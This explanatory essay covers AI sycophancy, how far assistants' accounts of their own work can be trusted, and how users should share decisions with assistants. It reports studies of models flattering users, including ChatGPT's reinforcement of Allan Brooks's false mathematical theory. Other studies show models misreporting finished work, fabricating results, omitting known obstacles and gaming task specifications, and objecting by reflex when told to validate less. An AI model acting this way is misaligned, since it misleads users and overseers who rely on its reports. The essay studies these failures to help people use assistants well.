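
In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions, with and without a user's opinion, which they phrased in 21 ways. With no opinion, the models averaged 57% correct. Accuracy fell to 28% when the user suggested a wrong answer using the most damaging phrasing, "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?"

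That result probably overstates the effect of "we", because a model that replies "X" has correctly reported what "we" think. The researchers also tried "We think the answer is X. What do *you* think the answer is?", and neither that nor any other phrasing caused a drop of more than 16 points. The next most damaging phrasing attributed the wrong answer to an expert in the field.

Users who sounded unsure also had the least influence. Every model moved somewhat towards the user's opinion, but it made almost no difference whether the user claimed to be an expert or warned the model not to disappoint them. Larger models were less likely to adopt a wrong opinion, so the leading commercial assistants may resist wrong opinions better than these averages suggest.

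In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) ran a similar test on personal problems and moral conflicts, where a user's feelings might matter more. They gave nine open models eight versions of each situation, changing only the social cues. Asking for reassurance or expressing distress often made the models more likely to agree. Offering a contrary framing or asking for an independent judgement tended to make agreement less likely.

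The charity worker could easily include several of these cues without meaning to. "We're so relieved the programme works! Does the report make that clear?" contains a verdict, a "we", a feeling and a request for reassurance. If the assistant replies that the programme is a success, she has learned very little. She could avoid these cues by writing, "Attendance rose from 40 to 52 and there was no comparison group. What could explain the rise?"

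### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own life with an AI model over eight rounds of chat. The researchers set the model to endorse what some participants had done and to disapprove of what the rest had done.

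People who used the endorsing model felt about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. The endorsing reply made them feel 43% more in the right in one experiment and 62% more in the other.

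People also preferred the model that agreed with them. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it somewhat more and were 13% more inclined to use it again, which fits the high ratings users gave to distorting conversations in Sharma and colleagues' study. Many described the model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from AI. Those who thought it came from AI trusted it less, but it swayed them just as much.

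Part of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves, because the comparison was with a model that disapproved. The researchers had considered a neutral model, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. This matters for anyone who asks for an edit, because if the assistant tightens the sentence "the programme works" without comment, the charity worker may well conclude that it found nothing wrong with the claim.

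### Allan Brooks's new mathematics

On 6 May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario who hadn't finished high school, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. He remarked that mathematicians seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". As Milton (2026) recounts in *Man vs. Machine*, the conversation led to a theory that numbers change over time, which ChatGPT named "chronoarithmics". ChatGPT told him the theory could break the encryption protecting banks and governments, and urged him to warn the authorities. Brooks wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police, among others.

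Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, according to DT Next, and each time it reassured him. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it answered "not even remotely crazy". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran the company's safety tools on one conversation of more than 200 messages. ChatGPT had agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86% of its messages and had told him he was unique in 91%.

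Brooks's fifty checks were less thorough than they sound because he was putting the same kind of question to the same chatbot, often in a way that invited reassurance. Asking a different chatbot didn't help at first either. When he described the theory to Google's Gemini, it replied that if the theory were viable, "This wouldn't just be genius." The praise was easier to notice than the condition attached to it.

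He stopped believing in the discovery on 24 May. None of the experts he had contacted had confirmed his findings, and he had realised that his earlier questions to Gemini had been leading. He opened a new chat, described the discovery as a hypothetical, and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For half an hour he pasted each chatbot's replies into the other, until ChatGPT replied that none of it was true. He sued OpenAI that November.

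Milton's account emphasises the neutral question, whereas DT Next credits the fresh conversation, in which Gemini received the whole story at once instead of piece by piece. Brooks changed both together, so we can't separate their effects. The journalists also gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of the ChatGPT conversation to continue, and both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had. The preceding conversation evidently matters, and switching to another company's model doesn't help much if the user brings the conversation along.

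This was an extreme case. A psychiatrist who read much of the transcript saw signs of a manic episode, although Brooks's therapist disagreed. Most people who are told that their question is brilliant don't react as Brooks did. But an inflated judgement of someone's work can do harm without causing a delusion. For example, it might persuade a charity to expand a programme that doesn't help anyone.

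### Why disbelief is no longer enough

Gemini gave Brooks the right answer without checking his mathematics. It judged from his description that he couldn't have made such a discovery with ChatGPT, and called the code-breaking ChatGPT had claimed "fundamentally impossible". In May 2025 it was sensible to assume that new mathematics from a chatbot was false.

A chatbot's involvement no longer shows that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is mistaken. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians using AI to do in a day work that once took weeks or months. Some of the new proof strategies came out of long chats with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Brooks spent his three weeks the same way. Since the article appeared in April, AI has proved major theorems. An amateur who reports a breakthrough after weeks with a chatbot is still probably mistaken.

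The cases differ in whether there is an outside check, whose result doesn't depend on how the conversation went. In mathematics, the strictest such check is a machine-checked proof. In Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete*, the mathematician Emily Riehl distinguishes AI proofs written in ordinary prose from formalised ones, written in a language that a computer can check line by line. She says that if an AI produces a prose proof that no human can follow, there is an argument for throwing it in the garbage and asking for a formalised one. The checking program accepts a step only if it follows from the rules, regardless of the author's enthusiasm. It can't assess whether the theorem is important, so even a verified result could come with an inflated description.

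Brooks could have tested his claim more simply by decoding a message that someone else had encrypted. A cryptography expert did send him some puzzles to crack. But the successes that had convinced him came from ChatGPT's own reports, which described fake successes when its real programs made little progress. His friends' enthusiasm wasn't an outside check either, because they were reacting to screenshots of the same conversation.

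No software can check the claim "the programme works" line by line. The charity worker's nearest equivalent is the comparison with a similar centre mentioned earlier, because that centre's figures don't depend on how she words her question.

### Newer models and the opposite fault

Newer models flatter less. Klem and Peters cite an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues held long simulated conversations with two OpenAI models and scored the intensity of their overt praise, with a maximum score of 3. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o averaged 1.66 and its successor, GPT-5, averaged 0.78.

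Accepting the user's framing has proved harder to reduce. These are the two models' results on ELEPHANT:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared both sides of a conflict | 40% | 22% |
| Accepted the framing in requests for advice | 94% | 82% |
| Accepted the framing of both sides of a conflict | 74% | 81% |
| Left an unsupported assumption unchallenged | 84% | 95% |

GPT-5 gave more consistent verdicts and questioned ordinary requests for advice a little more often, but it was worse at challenging unsupported statements such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". ChatGPT-5.3's results in the app suggest that this problem lasted into 2026, although OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. A user who notices that an assistant has stopped saying "Brilliant question" may therefore conclude too early that it judges independently.

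Telling a model to stop affirming users can make it object by reflex. When Cheng and colleagues instructed models to be less validating or less accepting, the models stopped affirming users even where affirmation was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" didn't fix this. GPT-4o then accepted the user's framing in only about 2% of requests for advice, whereas people had accepted it in 60%. But it became more compliant with unsupported assumptions, leaving 98% of them unchallenged.

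Current models can also undervalue good work without any such instruction. In Zyskind's test, GPT-6 Astra made new research sound old. In the test by Liao and colleagues, it weakened some claims that the full papers supported. In both cases the user would have received too little credit, the reverse of what happened to Brooks.

A good assistant should accept sound corrections and resist unsound ones. Sinha (2026) found in *SycoBench-600* that a model's willingness to change its answer doesn't by itself show that it can tell sound corrections from unsound ones. More encouragingly, Seo and colleagues found that in most model families, larger models were less likely to give up a right answer for a user's wrong one and more likely to give up a wrong answer for a user's right one.

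Automatic objections are as uninformative as automatic praise. If the assistant in the earlier calculation automatically objected half the time, instead of automatically agreeing, it would object to 95% of false claims and 55% of true ones. If the charity worker tells it to be ruthless, it may object to "attendance rose" as well as "the programme works", and she will still have to work out which to cut.

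## How far can an assistant's account of its own work be trusted?

Suppose the charity worker now gives the assistant a folder containing a year of scanned registers, her grant application and six interviews, and asks for a finished report. An hour later she receives 12 pages and a closing note: "I checked every figure against the registers, corrected two errors in the attendance table and strengthened the findings. The report is ready to send."

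If she is busy, she may read little besides the note. It makes several claims, some of which could be true while others are false, even though it sounds like a single statement from a competent colleague.

| Part of the account | What the note tells her | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant did | It corrected two errors | The original figures were right |
| What it tested | It checked every figure | It opened only the first few registers |
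| What it left out | Nothing, by implication | Three scans were unreadable, so it estimated those months |
| How good the result is | The report is ready to send | The funder asked about loneliness, and the report is about attendance |

The assistant is better placed than the worker to know what it did, tested and skipped. It works by issuing commands, such as opening a file, and reading the results. The model can still read most of this record of commands and results when it writes the closing note, whereas the worker may see only the note. But the model composes the note as it does any other text, rather than copying it from the record, so it can leave out a failed command or describe a check that never happened. On long jobs, the software may also have replaced the early part of the record with a summary to save space.

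The record doesn't show whether the report is good. That depends on what the funder wants and what the charity counts as success, which the assistant may not know. The assistant also judges the report with the same abilities it used to write it, so if it could see that "the programme works" was too strong, it would probably have written something else.

A self-review is useful only if it catches mistakes that the writing process missed. Suppose 20 out of 100 drafts contain a serious mistake. If the assistant's review catches half of them, it will pass 90 drafts, and 11% of those will still contain a serious mistake. If it catches only two, it will pass 98, and 18% of those will. In the second case, a worker who reads "I reviewed the report and found no problems" has little more reason to trust the draft than before the review, when the chance of a serious mistake was 20%.

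### Reports of work that never happened

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, according to the business publication Inc. Russia. Ten specialists from US national laboratories prepared the problems. The systems had powerful computers, internet access and no time limit, and each wrote a paper on every problem, 135 in all.

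About 114 of the papers failed a scientific integrity check, most often because they described work the system hadn't done. Some gave figures that contradicted the system's own logs. In 21 cases, the system narrowed the problem without disclosing that it had done so. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 papers without a violation, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four. The other six systems had at least one violation in every paper.

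These rates are much higher than a user should expect on everyday tasks, because the problems were unsolved and a system that can't finish a job has more opportunities to misreport it. GPT-6 Astra also did the grading, and human scientists agreed with its assessments of scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. Its grading is probably more reliable on whether a paper contradicts a log, since that is more a factual question than a judgment of quality.

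The study also suggests that a long run is poor evidence of careful work. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent an average of 19.5 hours on each problem and did badly, while GPT-6 Astra's median time was 1.3 hours.

Developers run similar tests on their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, such as claims to have completed an action or verified a result. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the model needed to search for information but its search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to leave this unmentioned.

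Those ratios show a large improvement between generations, but not how often a user will encounter a false report. OpenAI selected the coding tasks to provoke dishonest behavior, and ran both tests without the instructions its products include to discourage dishonesty.

A simulation of more ordinary work gives a rough idea of how often assistants still misreport what they did. OpenAI had GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of Astra, redo about 50,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Automated review flagged lower-severity misbehaviour in 14.8% of them, compared with 19.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Deception and concealed uncertainty were among the faults that fell most. The flags also cover faults unrelated to reporting, such as ignoring instructions, so the rate of misleading accounts must be lower than 14.8%.

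But progress hasn't been steady. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". OpenAI reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). In October 2026, OpenAI also reported that one of its agents had falsely denied what it had done.

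### Gaps the assistant didn't notice

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because they give the reader nothing to check. If an assistant compiling an attendance table can't open the March register and estimates that month from February and April, the table looks the same as it would with the real figure. A more honest assistant would mention the problem, but it can report only the gaps it noticed.

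Better models may leave more errors that are hard to notice. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, imitates projects that last several weeks, with information scattered across thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results, while stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from combining several sources. The leading model at the time, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the 91 tasks.

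The charity's folder might contain an email about the centre starting to count repeat visitors in May and a register showing attendance rising that month. Neither file looks wrong by itself, so an assistant that never connected them could describe everything it did truthfully and still hand over a misleading report. The worker probably won't notice the missing connection in a polished report, as they would have noticed an unusable file.

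Summaries can also leave out the limits of a finding. In a 2025 study of generalization bias, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original scientific texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B stated the results too broadly in 26% to 73% of cases. Most of the models overgeneralized even when the researchers explicitly asked for accuracy.

In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in human ones. If 10% of human summaries had this fault, for example, about 35% of AI summaries would. Newer models in the study also tended to do worse than older ones.

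All ten are now out of date, and the evidence on their successors is mixed. When Liao and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to address reviewers' concerns, it was more likely to weaken claims too much. Even so, a user should be more careful with the assistant's summary of its own work than with its edits to her draft. She knows which qualifications were in her draft, but if the assistant read the interviews for her, she won't notice that it changed "two of the six felt less lonely" to "participants felt less lonely".

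### Whether the work is good

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standard they apply to human employees. The two best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

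Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a 65% score is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had submitted it. The missing 35% may also be the harder part. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. None of the six models it tested met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so a user who chose between them by that index would have missed this difference in the quality of their work.

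On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Their choice of key findings can mislead. In the October tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them.

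A user who checked the log would have found that the experiment took place and that 22% of the runs failed, but the mistake was in the framing. The charity worker's assistant would make much the same mistake if it couldn't read the March register and so reported that "engagement collapsed in March".

More revision may not fix the problem of relying on first attempts. In a drawing experiment by the startup TryAI, described in IBM's *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026), four models drew with simulated pencils and could stop at any time to compare their work with the target. In all eight runs that the researchers scored, the finished drawing was worse than an earlier version. Gemini 3.6 Flash reviewed its Mona Lisa 22 times, but its best score came at about the fifth attempt.

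The score measured structural similarity to the painting, and the result may not carry over to writing. Still, the model may stop at a weak first draft, or revise past its best one, because it can't tell which version is best. If so, asking the assistant to "make it better" five times doesn't guarantee that the fifth report will be better than the second.

An assistant's account of its work can be unreliable even when the task has a numerical target. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes an attempt to have models beat the human speed record for training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. Claude's Fable model cut the time from 1.98 seconds to 1.828. But it also gamed the task. Some of its apparent gains met the letter of the rules without being real improvements, and people had to regrade its solution to separate the two.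 The model did some of the gaming knowingly and some unknowingly, so even an honest account from it would not have exposed everything.

### Comparing its work with the user's

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. So if a user and an assistant each write an opening paragraph and the user asks the assistant to choose between them, the assistant's choice of its own is weak evidence that its paragraph is better. The same bias may have helped GPT-6 Astra in the Carnegie Mellon study, where it graded its own papers as well as its competitors'.

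It's unclear how this preference combines with the tendency to flatter users. An assistant may praise a user's draft to please her if it knows which one is hers, and may otherwise favour its own style. She can't tell from the verdict alone which tendency was stronger.

Models also misjudge how original their ideas are. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, in exercises with teams of specialists. Anthropic found the model highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and to which technical details were important. For example, the model overestimated how new a minor variation on existing work was. Mowshowitz quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

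This is the opposite of what Zyskind found, since GPT-6 Astra made other people's new research sound old. The two results don't conflict, because the tasks and models differ, but they mean a user can't correct an assistant's account just by assuming that every claim of novelty is exaggerated.

Models do better on narrow, clearly defined tasks, where a good result is easier to describe. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step. So the worker has more reason to believe the assistant when it says her bar chart is ready than when it says the whole report is. Epoch's staff could leave the chart to the model because they had compared its charts with what they expected from a colleague.

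### Confidence and calibration

An account of finished work also conveys how sure the assistant is. An assistant is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the statements it makes with 80% confidence should be true. When it has no idea, it should decline to answer or make its doubt clear.

Leading models differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and, among those a model doesn't answer correctly, calculates the share it answered wrongly rather than declined. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

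The firm calls this the "hallucination rate", which is easy to mistake for the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first has a hallucination rate of 59%, so it guesses wrong on about 24 of the other 40 and declines the rest, and 28% of all its answers are wrong. The second has a rate of 4%, and under 3% of its answers are wrong.

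A model that knows more can guess more often and still get a smaller share of its answers wrong. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, knows the answers to 90, and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest. About 6% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with about 9% for a model that knows only 30 and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest. The user needs to know both how much a model knows and how readily it guesses.

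An assistant should find it easier to report which files it opened than to recall an obscure fact, because the record of the files is available to it. But many reports mix the two. "The centre opened in 2019" might come from the grant application or be a guess, and it would read the same either way.

Users often can't make up for this by judging how convincing an answer sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

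When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So expressions of doubt can help, as long as they track the model's actual chance of being right. The stated confidence of the agents in the trivia tournaments was much less useful.

None of these experiments used notes about finished work, but length could easily have the same effect there. A closing note that describes twelve checks will probably reassure the charity worker more than one that describes three, even if the assistant ran the same three checks both times.

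## How does unequal knowledge change who should lead?

A closing note that lists twelve checks may reassure the charity worker partly because she doesn't know which checks matter. An evaluation specialist would know which ones matter but, unlike the worker, wouldn't know that a similar service nearby closed in the month attendance rose.

Users and assistants can differ in field knowledge and in private context. Field knowledge is general knowledge of a subject, such as how evaluators estimate a programme's effect or what a contract clause usually means. Outside their own speciality, most users have less of it than a leading assistant. Private context is what the user knows about the aims, people, history and constraints of the work but hasn't told the assistant. The user normally knows more of the context, although an assistant that can search an organisation's files may know things about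 a job that its user doesn't.

### Four combinations

Usually, the assistant knows the field better and the user knows the job better. The charity worker is in this position when explaining the rise in attendance. She should say what the report is for, and the assistant should lead on method. The assistant should probably also ask most of the early questions, because she knows hundreds of things about the centre and can't tell which an evaluator would want to hear.

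A user who knows more about both should lead throughout. Suppose an evaluator has run ten studies like this one and has worked with the charity since it opened. She can state the framing in a paragraph and leave the assistant to draft and tidy. She should still read its objections, since the trivia experts were most likely to reject good advice when they felt sure.

Some users know the field but are new to the project. A lawyer who joins a case in its third year may face 40,000 documents that an assistant can search. She knows which facts would matter in court, so she should choose the questions and have the assistant find the passages that answer them. If she asks for a summary of the case instead, the assistant will decide what the case is about before she has.

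Finally, the assistant may know more about both the programme and how to evaluate it. A new employee takes over the charity's programme in her first week, with no training in evaluation, and the assistant has five years of files. She would be sensible to let it explain the programme and propose the first outline. This should be temporary, and the charity still decides the goals. She should also show the outline to a trustee who remembers why the programme began, because the files may not record the reason.

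One gap is much easier to close than the other. The worker can mention the closed service in ten seconds, but she would need years to learn what an evaluator knows. A user who leads only because of her private context can therefore often share it and let the assistant do more. But some of that context is confidential or hard to put into words, and she won't think to mention everything.

### Keeping the right to decide but not the decision

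The worker can reject anything the assistant proposes, but she may not be the one making the decisions. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, a company's shareholders have formal authority over its board, but the board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose.

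In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and an agent choose among projects that look identical until somebody investigates them. At least one would be very bad. If the principal has investigated, she picks her favourite. If only the agent has investigated, he recommends his own favourite. She is free to reject it, but she lets him decide because his favourite is, on average, better than a blind choice or doing nothing.

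The model includes a measure of how closely their interests match, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence. In the simplest version, it is the probability that both prefer the same project. The principal then gets her preferred project with probability

*E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α*

where *E* is the probability that she is informed, *e* the probability that the agent is, and *α* the congruence.

Suppose the charity report involves 100 small choices, such as which figure to put first. The worker looks into 20 of them. The assistant makes recommendations on 76 of the other 80, and she accepts them all, so it in effect decides those 76 even though she had the right to decide all 100. If 70% of its recommendations match what she would have chosen, she ends up with her preferred choice on about 73 of the 100.

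Looking into 40 choices would bring the 73 to 80. Telling the assistant enough about the charity to raise their agreement from 70% to 90% would bring it to 88. These figures are invented, but they show why half an hour explaining the job can help more than another hour checking the result.

Lack of time makes the loss of control worse. Aghion and Tirole note that an overloaded principal endorses many poor projects without wanting to. They also mention company directors and outside thesis jurors, who usually have to approve whatever they receive if they get involved only after the document is finished. A worker who first opens the 12-page report an hour before the deadline is in the same position.

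Part of the case for leaving employees alone is that they put in more effort when they expect to get their way. An assistant will work on a report whether or not the user rejected its last one, so the user has less reason to hold back from overruling it. Its recommendations may differ from the user's preferences because of its training or because it lacks context, whereas an employee's may differ because the employee wants an easier job or a promotion. Aghion and Tirole suggest that managers can bring subordinates' choices closer to what they want through recruitment, training and rules about what subordinates may do. The user can do something similar by choosing a suitable model, explaining the aims and listing the claims that the report must not make.

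### Knowing what to hand over

The worker also has to decide which 20 choices to look into herself. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, found that people are bad at this kind of decision. In their experiments, either a person or an AI classified each case, and the AI was more accurate. The pair did better than the AI alone when the AI chose which cases to pass to the person, but not when the person chose which cases to pass to the AI.

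In the 2019 working paper *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of metaknowledge, meaning that people couldn't correctly assess their own abilities. Distrust of AI doesn't explain it, since people tried diligently to follow a delegation strategy that the researchers gave them. The researchers describe the lack of metaknowledge as an unconscious trait, which makes it harder to correct than open reluctance to use AI.

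An example shows how much metaknowledge matters. Suppose an assistant would get 80% of any set of questions right. A user would get 95% right on 50 questions close to her own work and 40% right on 50 others. If she keeps the first group and hands over the second, together they get about 88 right, compared with 80 if the assistant answers all 100. If she can't tell the groups apart and keeps half of each, they get about 74. She would have done better to hand over everything, even though she is better than the assistant on half the questions.

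Letting the assistant decide what to hand back, as the experiments might suggest, works only if it can tell where it is weak. A classifier can rank cases by confidence and pass on the doubtful ones, but chat assistants vary widely in how readily they admit ignorance, as the hallucination rates in the previous section showed. An assistant that doesn't know about the closed service has no reason to mark its explanation of the attendance figures as doubtful.

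### Writing the draft or criticising it

An assistant with useful field knowledge can contribute it in different ways. Chen and Chan (2024) compared two of them in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*. They asked experts and non-experts to write an advertisement, with or without a language model. Some of those with a model used it as a ghostwriter, which produced most of the text, and others used it as a sounding board, which commented on their drafts. Chen and Chan then ran the advertisements on social media and counted clicks.

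Non-experts wrote better advertisements when they used the model as a sounding board, and their text became more like the experts'. Using it as a ghostwriter gave no significant benefit and made the experts' advertisements worse. Chen and Chan's analysis of the texts suggests that people stayed too close to the model's draft.

This result fits the first of the four combinations. A model used as a sounding board gives non-experts field knowledge they lack, but the draft still starts from what the writer knows and wants to say. When the model is a ghostwriter, the writer starts from its framing and has to notice what is missing. Experts had the most to lose from starting there because their own first drafts would have been good.

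The experiment used models that are now several generations old, and a current one might write an advertisement that experts could use with little change. Anchoring may well persist with better models, since a good draft gives the writer even less reason to start again. Clicks also measure only whether an advertisement attracts people.

Some people also get more from an assistant than others with similar access. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and for whom using generative AI affects creativity*, found in a workplace field experiment that AI assistance improved creativity mainly among employees who used more metacognitive strategies, such as planning how to approach a task, monitoring how it is going and changing course when it goes badly. The researchers assigned the AI assistance but not the strategies, so the employees who used more of them may have differed in other ways. Still, the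 finding fits Fügener and colleagues' view that working well with AI depends partly on understanding one's own thinking.

### Who should ask the questions?

A patient with a headache, for example, knows when it began and how bad it is, but may not know that the doctor most needs to hear if it came on suddenly.

In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether language models help the public decide what to do about symptoms. Reuters (2026) reports that the researchers worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening brain haemorrhage. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance, in 56.3%. When people read the scenarios and consulted the same models, they identified a relevant condition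 in less than 34.5% of cases and the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than people who used other methods, such as an internet search.

Much of the models' knowledge evidently never reached the final decision. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and according to Nature Asia (2026), people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information. The models also sometimes gave misleading or wrong information, so better questions might have helped but wouldn't have fixed everything.

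In Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026, the AI started with a patient's initial complaint, then chose which questions to ask and which tests to order. The system coordinates several AI agents that work like a panel of doctors. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, it correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, it scored 80.3%, against the doctors' 46.8%.

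| | Bean and colleagues | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided what information came up | Mostly the member of the public | The AI |
| Who supplied the information | A person who had read a scenario | A second AI system with the case file |
| Correct condition identified | Less than 34.5% | 83.2% and 80.3% |
| Comparison | 94.9% for models given the whole scenario | 36.1% and 46.8% for doctors |

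Together, the studies suggest that whoever knows the field should lead the inquiry, even when the other person has all the facts, because knowing which facts to ask for is part of knowing the field. But the studies differ in too many ways to show how much the questioning mattered.

Bean and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-4o. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5, one of the models behind Microsoft's best results, scored 78.9% on the difficult cases with only a short prompt, so most of the accuracy came from the model and the panel added about four points. The panel did not noticeably improve results on the emergency cases. The doctors in Microsoft's study also chose their own questions, so the study compared two ways of leading an inquiry rather than comparing leading with following. Each doctor was a generalist working alone, although specialists or teams usually handle cases this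 hard.

Microsoft's system also had an easier patient to question. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), the second AI system answered in writing from the file and could invent an answer when the file had none. A frightened person, by contrast, might misunderstand the question or leave out something embarrassing. Bean and colleagues concluded that simulated conversations fail to predict the problems real users have, and this applies to Microsoft's study too.

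A direct test would give the same model to similar patients and randomly assign either the model or the patient to lead the conversation. Neither study did this. Microsoft plans to try its system with consenting patients at a Boston hospital and compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions. That would show how the system performs with real patients, but not what would happen if the patients led the conversation.

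Still, the charity worker can try the idea with little effort. Before asking why attendance rose, she could ask the assistant what an evaluator would need to know. It might ask whether the centre changed how it counts visitors, whether the season matters and whether anything nearby opened or closed. The last question would prompt her to mention the fact she hadn't thought to include.

She shouldn't rely only on the assistant's questions, though, because questions also frame the work. If all twelve are about attendance, she may answer every one correctly and never say that the trustees care about loneliness. She should state the purpose first and, at the end, add anything important the assistant didn't ask about.

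### How a novice can assess an expert

The worker needs some reason to think the assistant knows more than she does before she lets it lead on method. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust without becoming an expert too. He lists five kinds of evidence: each expert's arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' assessments of each expert, signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

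Arguments are hard for a novice to use because many of their steps are what Goldman calls esoteric, which means only someone with the expertise can tell whether they are true. A novice can check the other statements, which he calls exoteric. If the assistant argues that 52 visitors are too few to rule out ordinary variation, the worker may be unable to judge the statistics, but she can check whether the number is right. A mistake about something she can check is a reason to doubt the rest of the argument.

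Goldman thinks a novice can also learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other can't, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth answers might also suggest knowledge, but he considers them far weaker evidence, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can appear better informed than they are. This kind of evidence is even weaker with an AI assistant, which can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection within seconds, even when the objection is correct. An assistant's ability to answer everything is therefore little evidence that it is right.

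Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's opinion, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this example isn't true in general. For instance, if a careful friend repeats everything her doctor says, but chose that doctor after checking his results, her agreement is some evidence that he is reliable. Two AI models may share some mistakes, but neither just copies the other, so a second model's agreement is also some evidence. It is weaker evidence than agreement from an evaluator who has examined the charity's data herself.

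Third-party assessments carry over to AI better. An assistant has benchmark scores and reports from independent testers where a human expert has degrees and professional licences. These can show that a model is good at statistics, or at least better than another model, but not that it understands this charity. Epoch AI's tests also showed that models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly on real work.

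Looking for bias also helps, but the user has to look for different things in an assistant than in a human expert. She might ask who is paying the expert, but with an assistant it is more useful to ask whether it is giving the answer she seemed to want or judging its own work.

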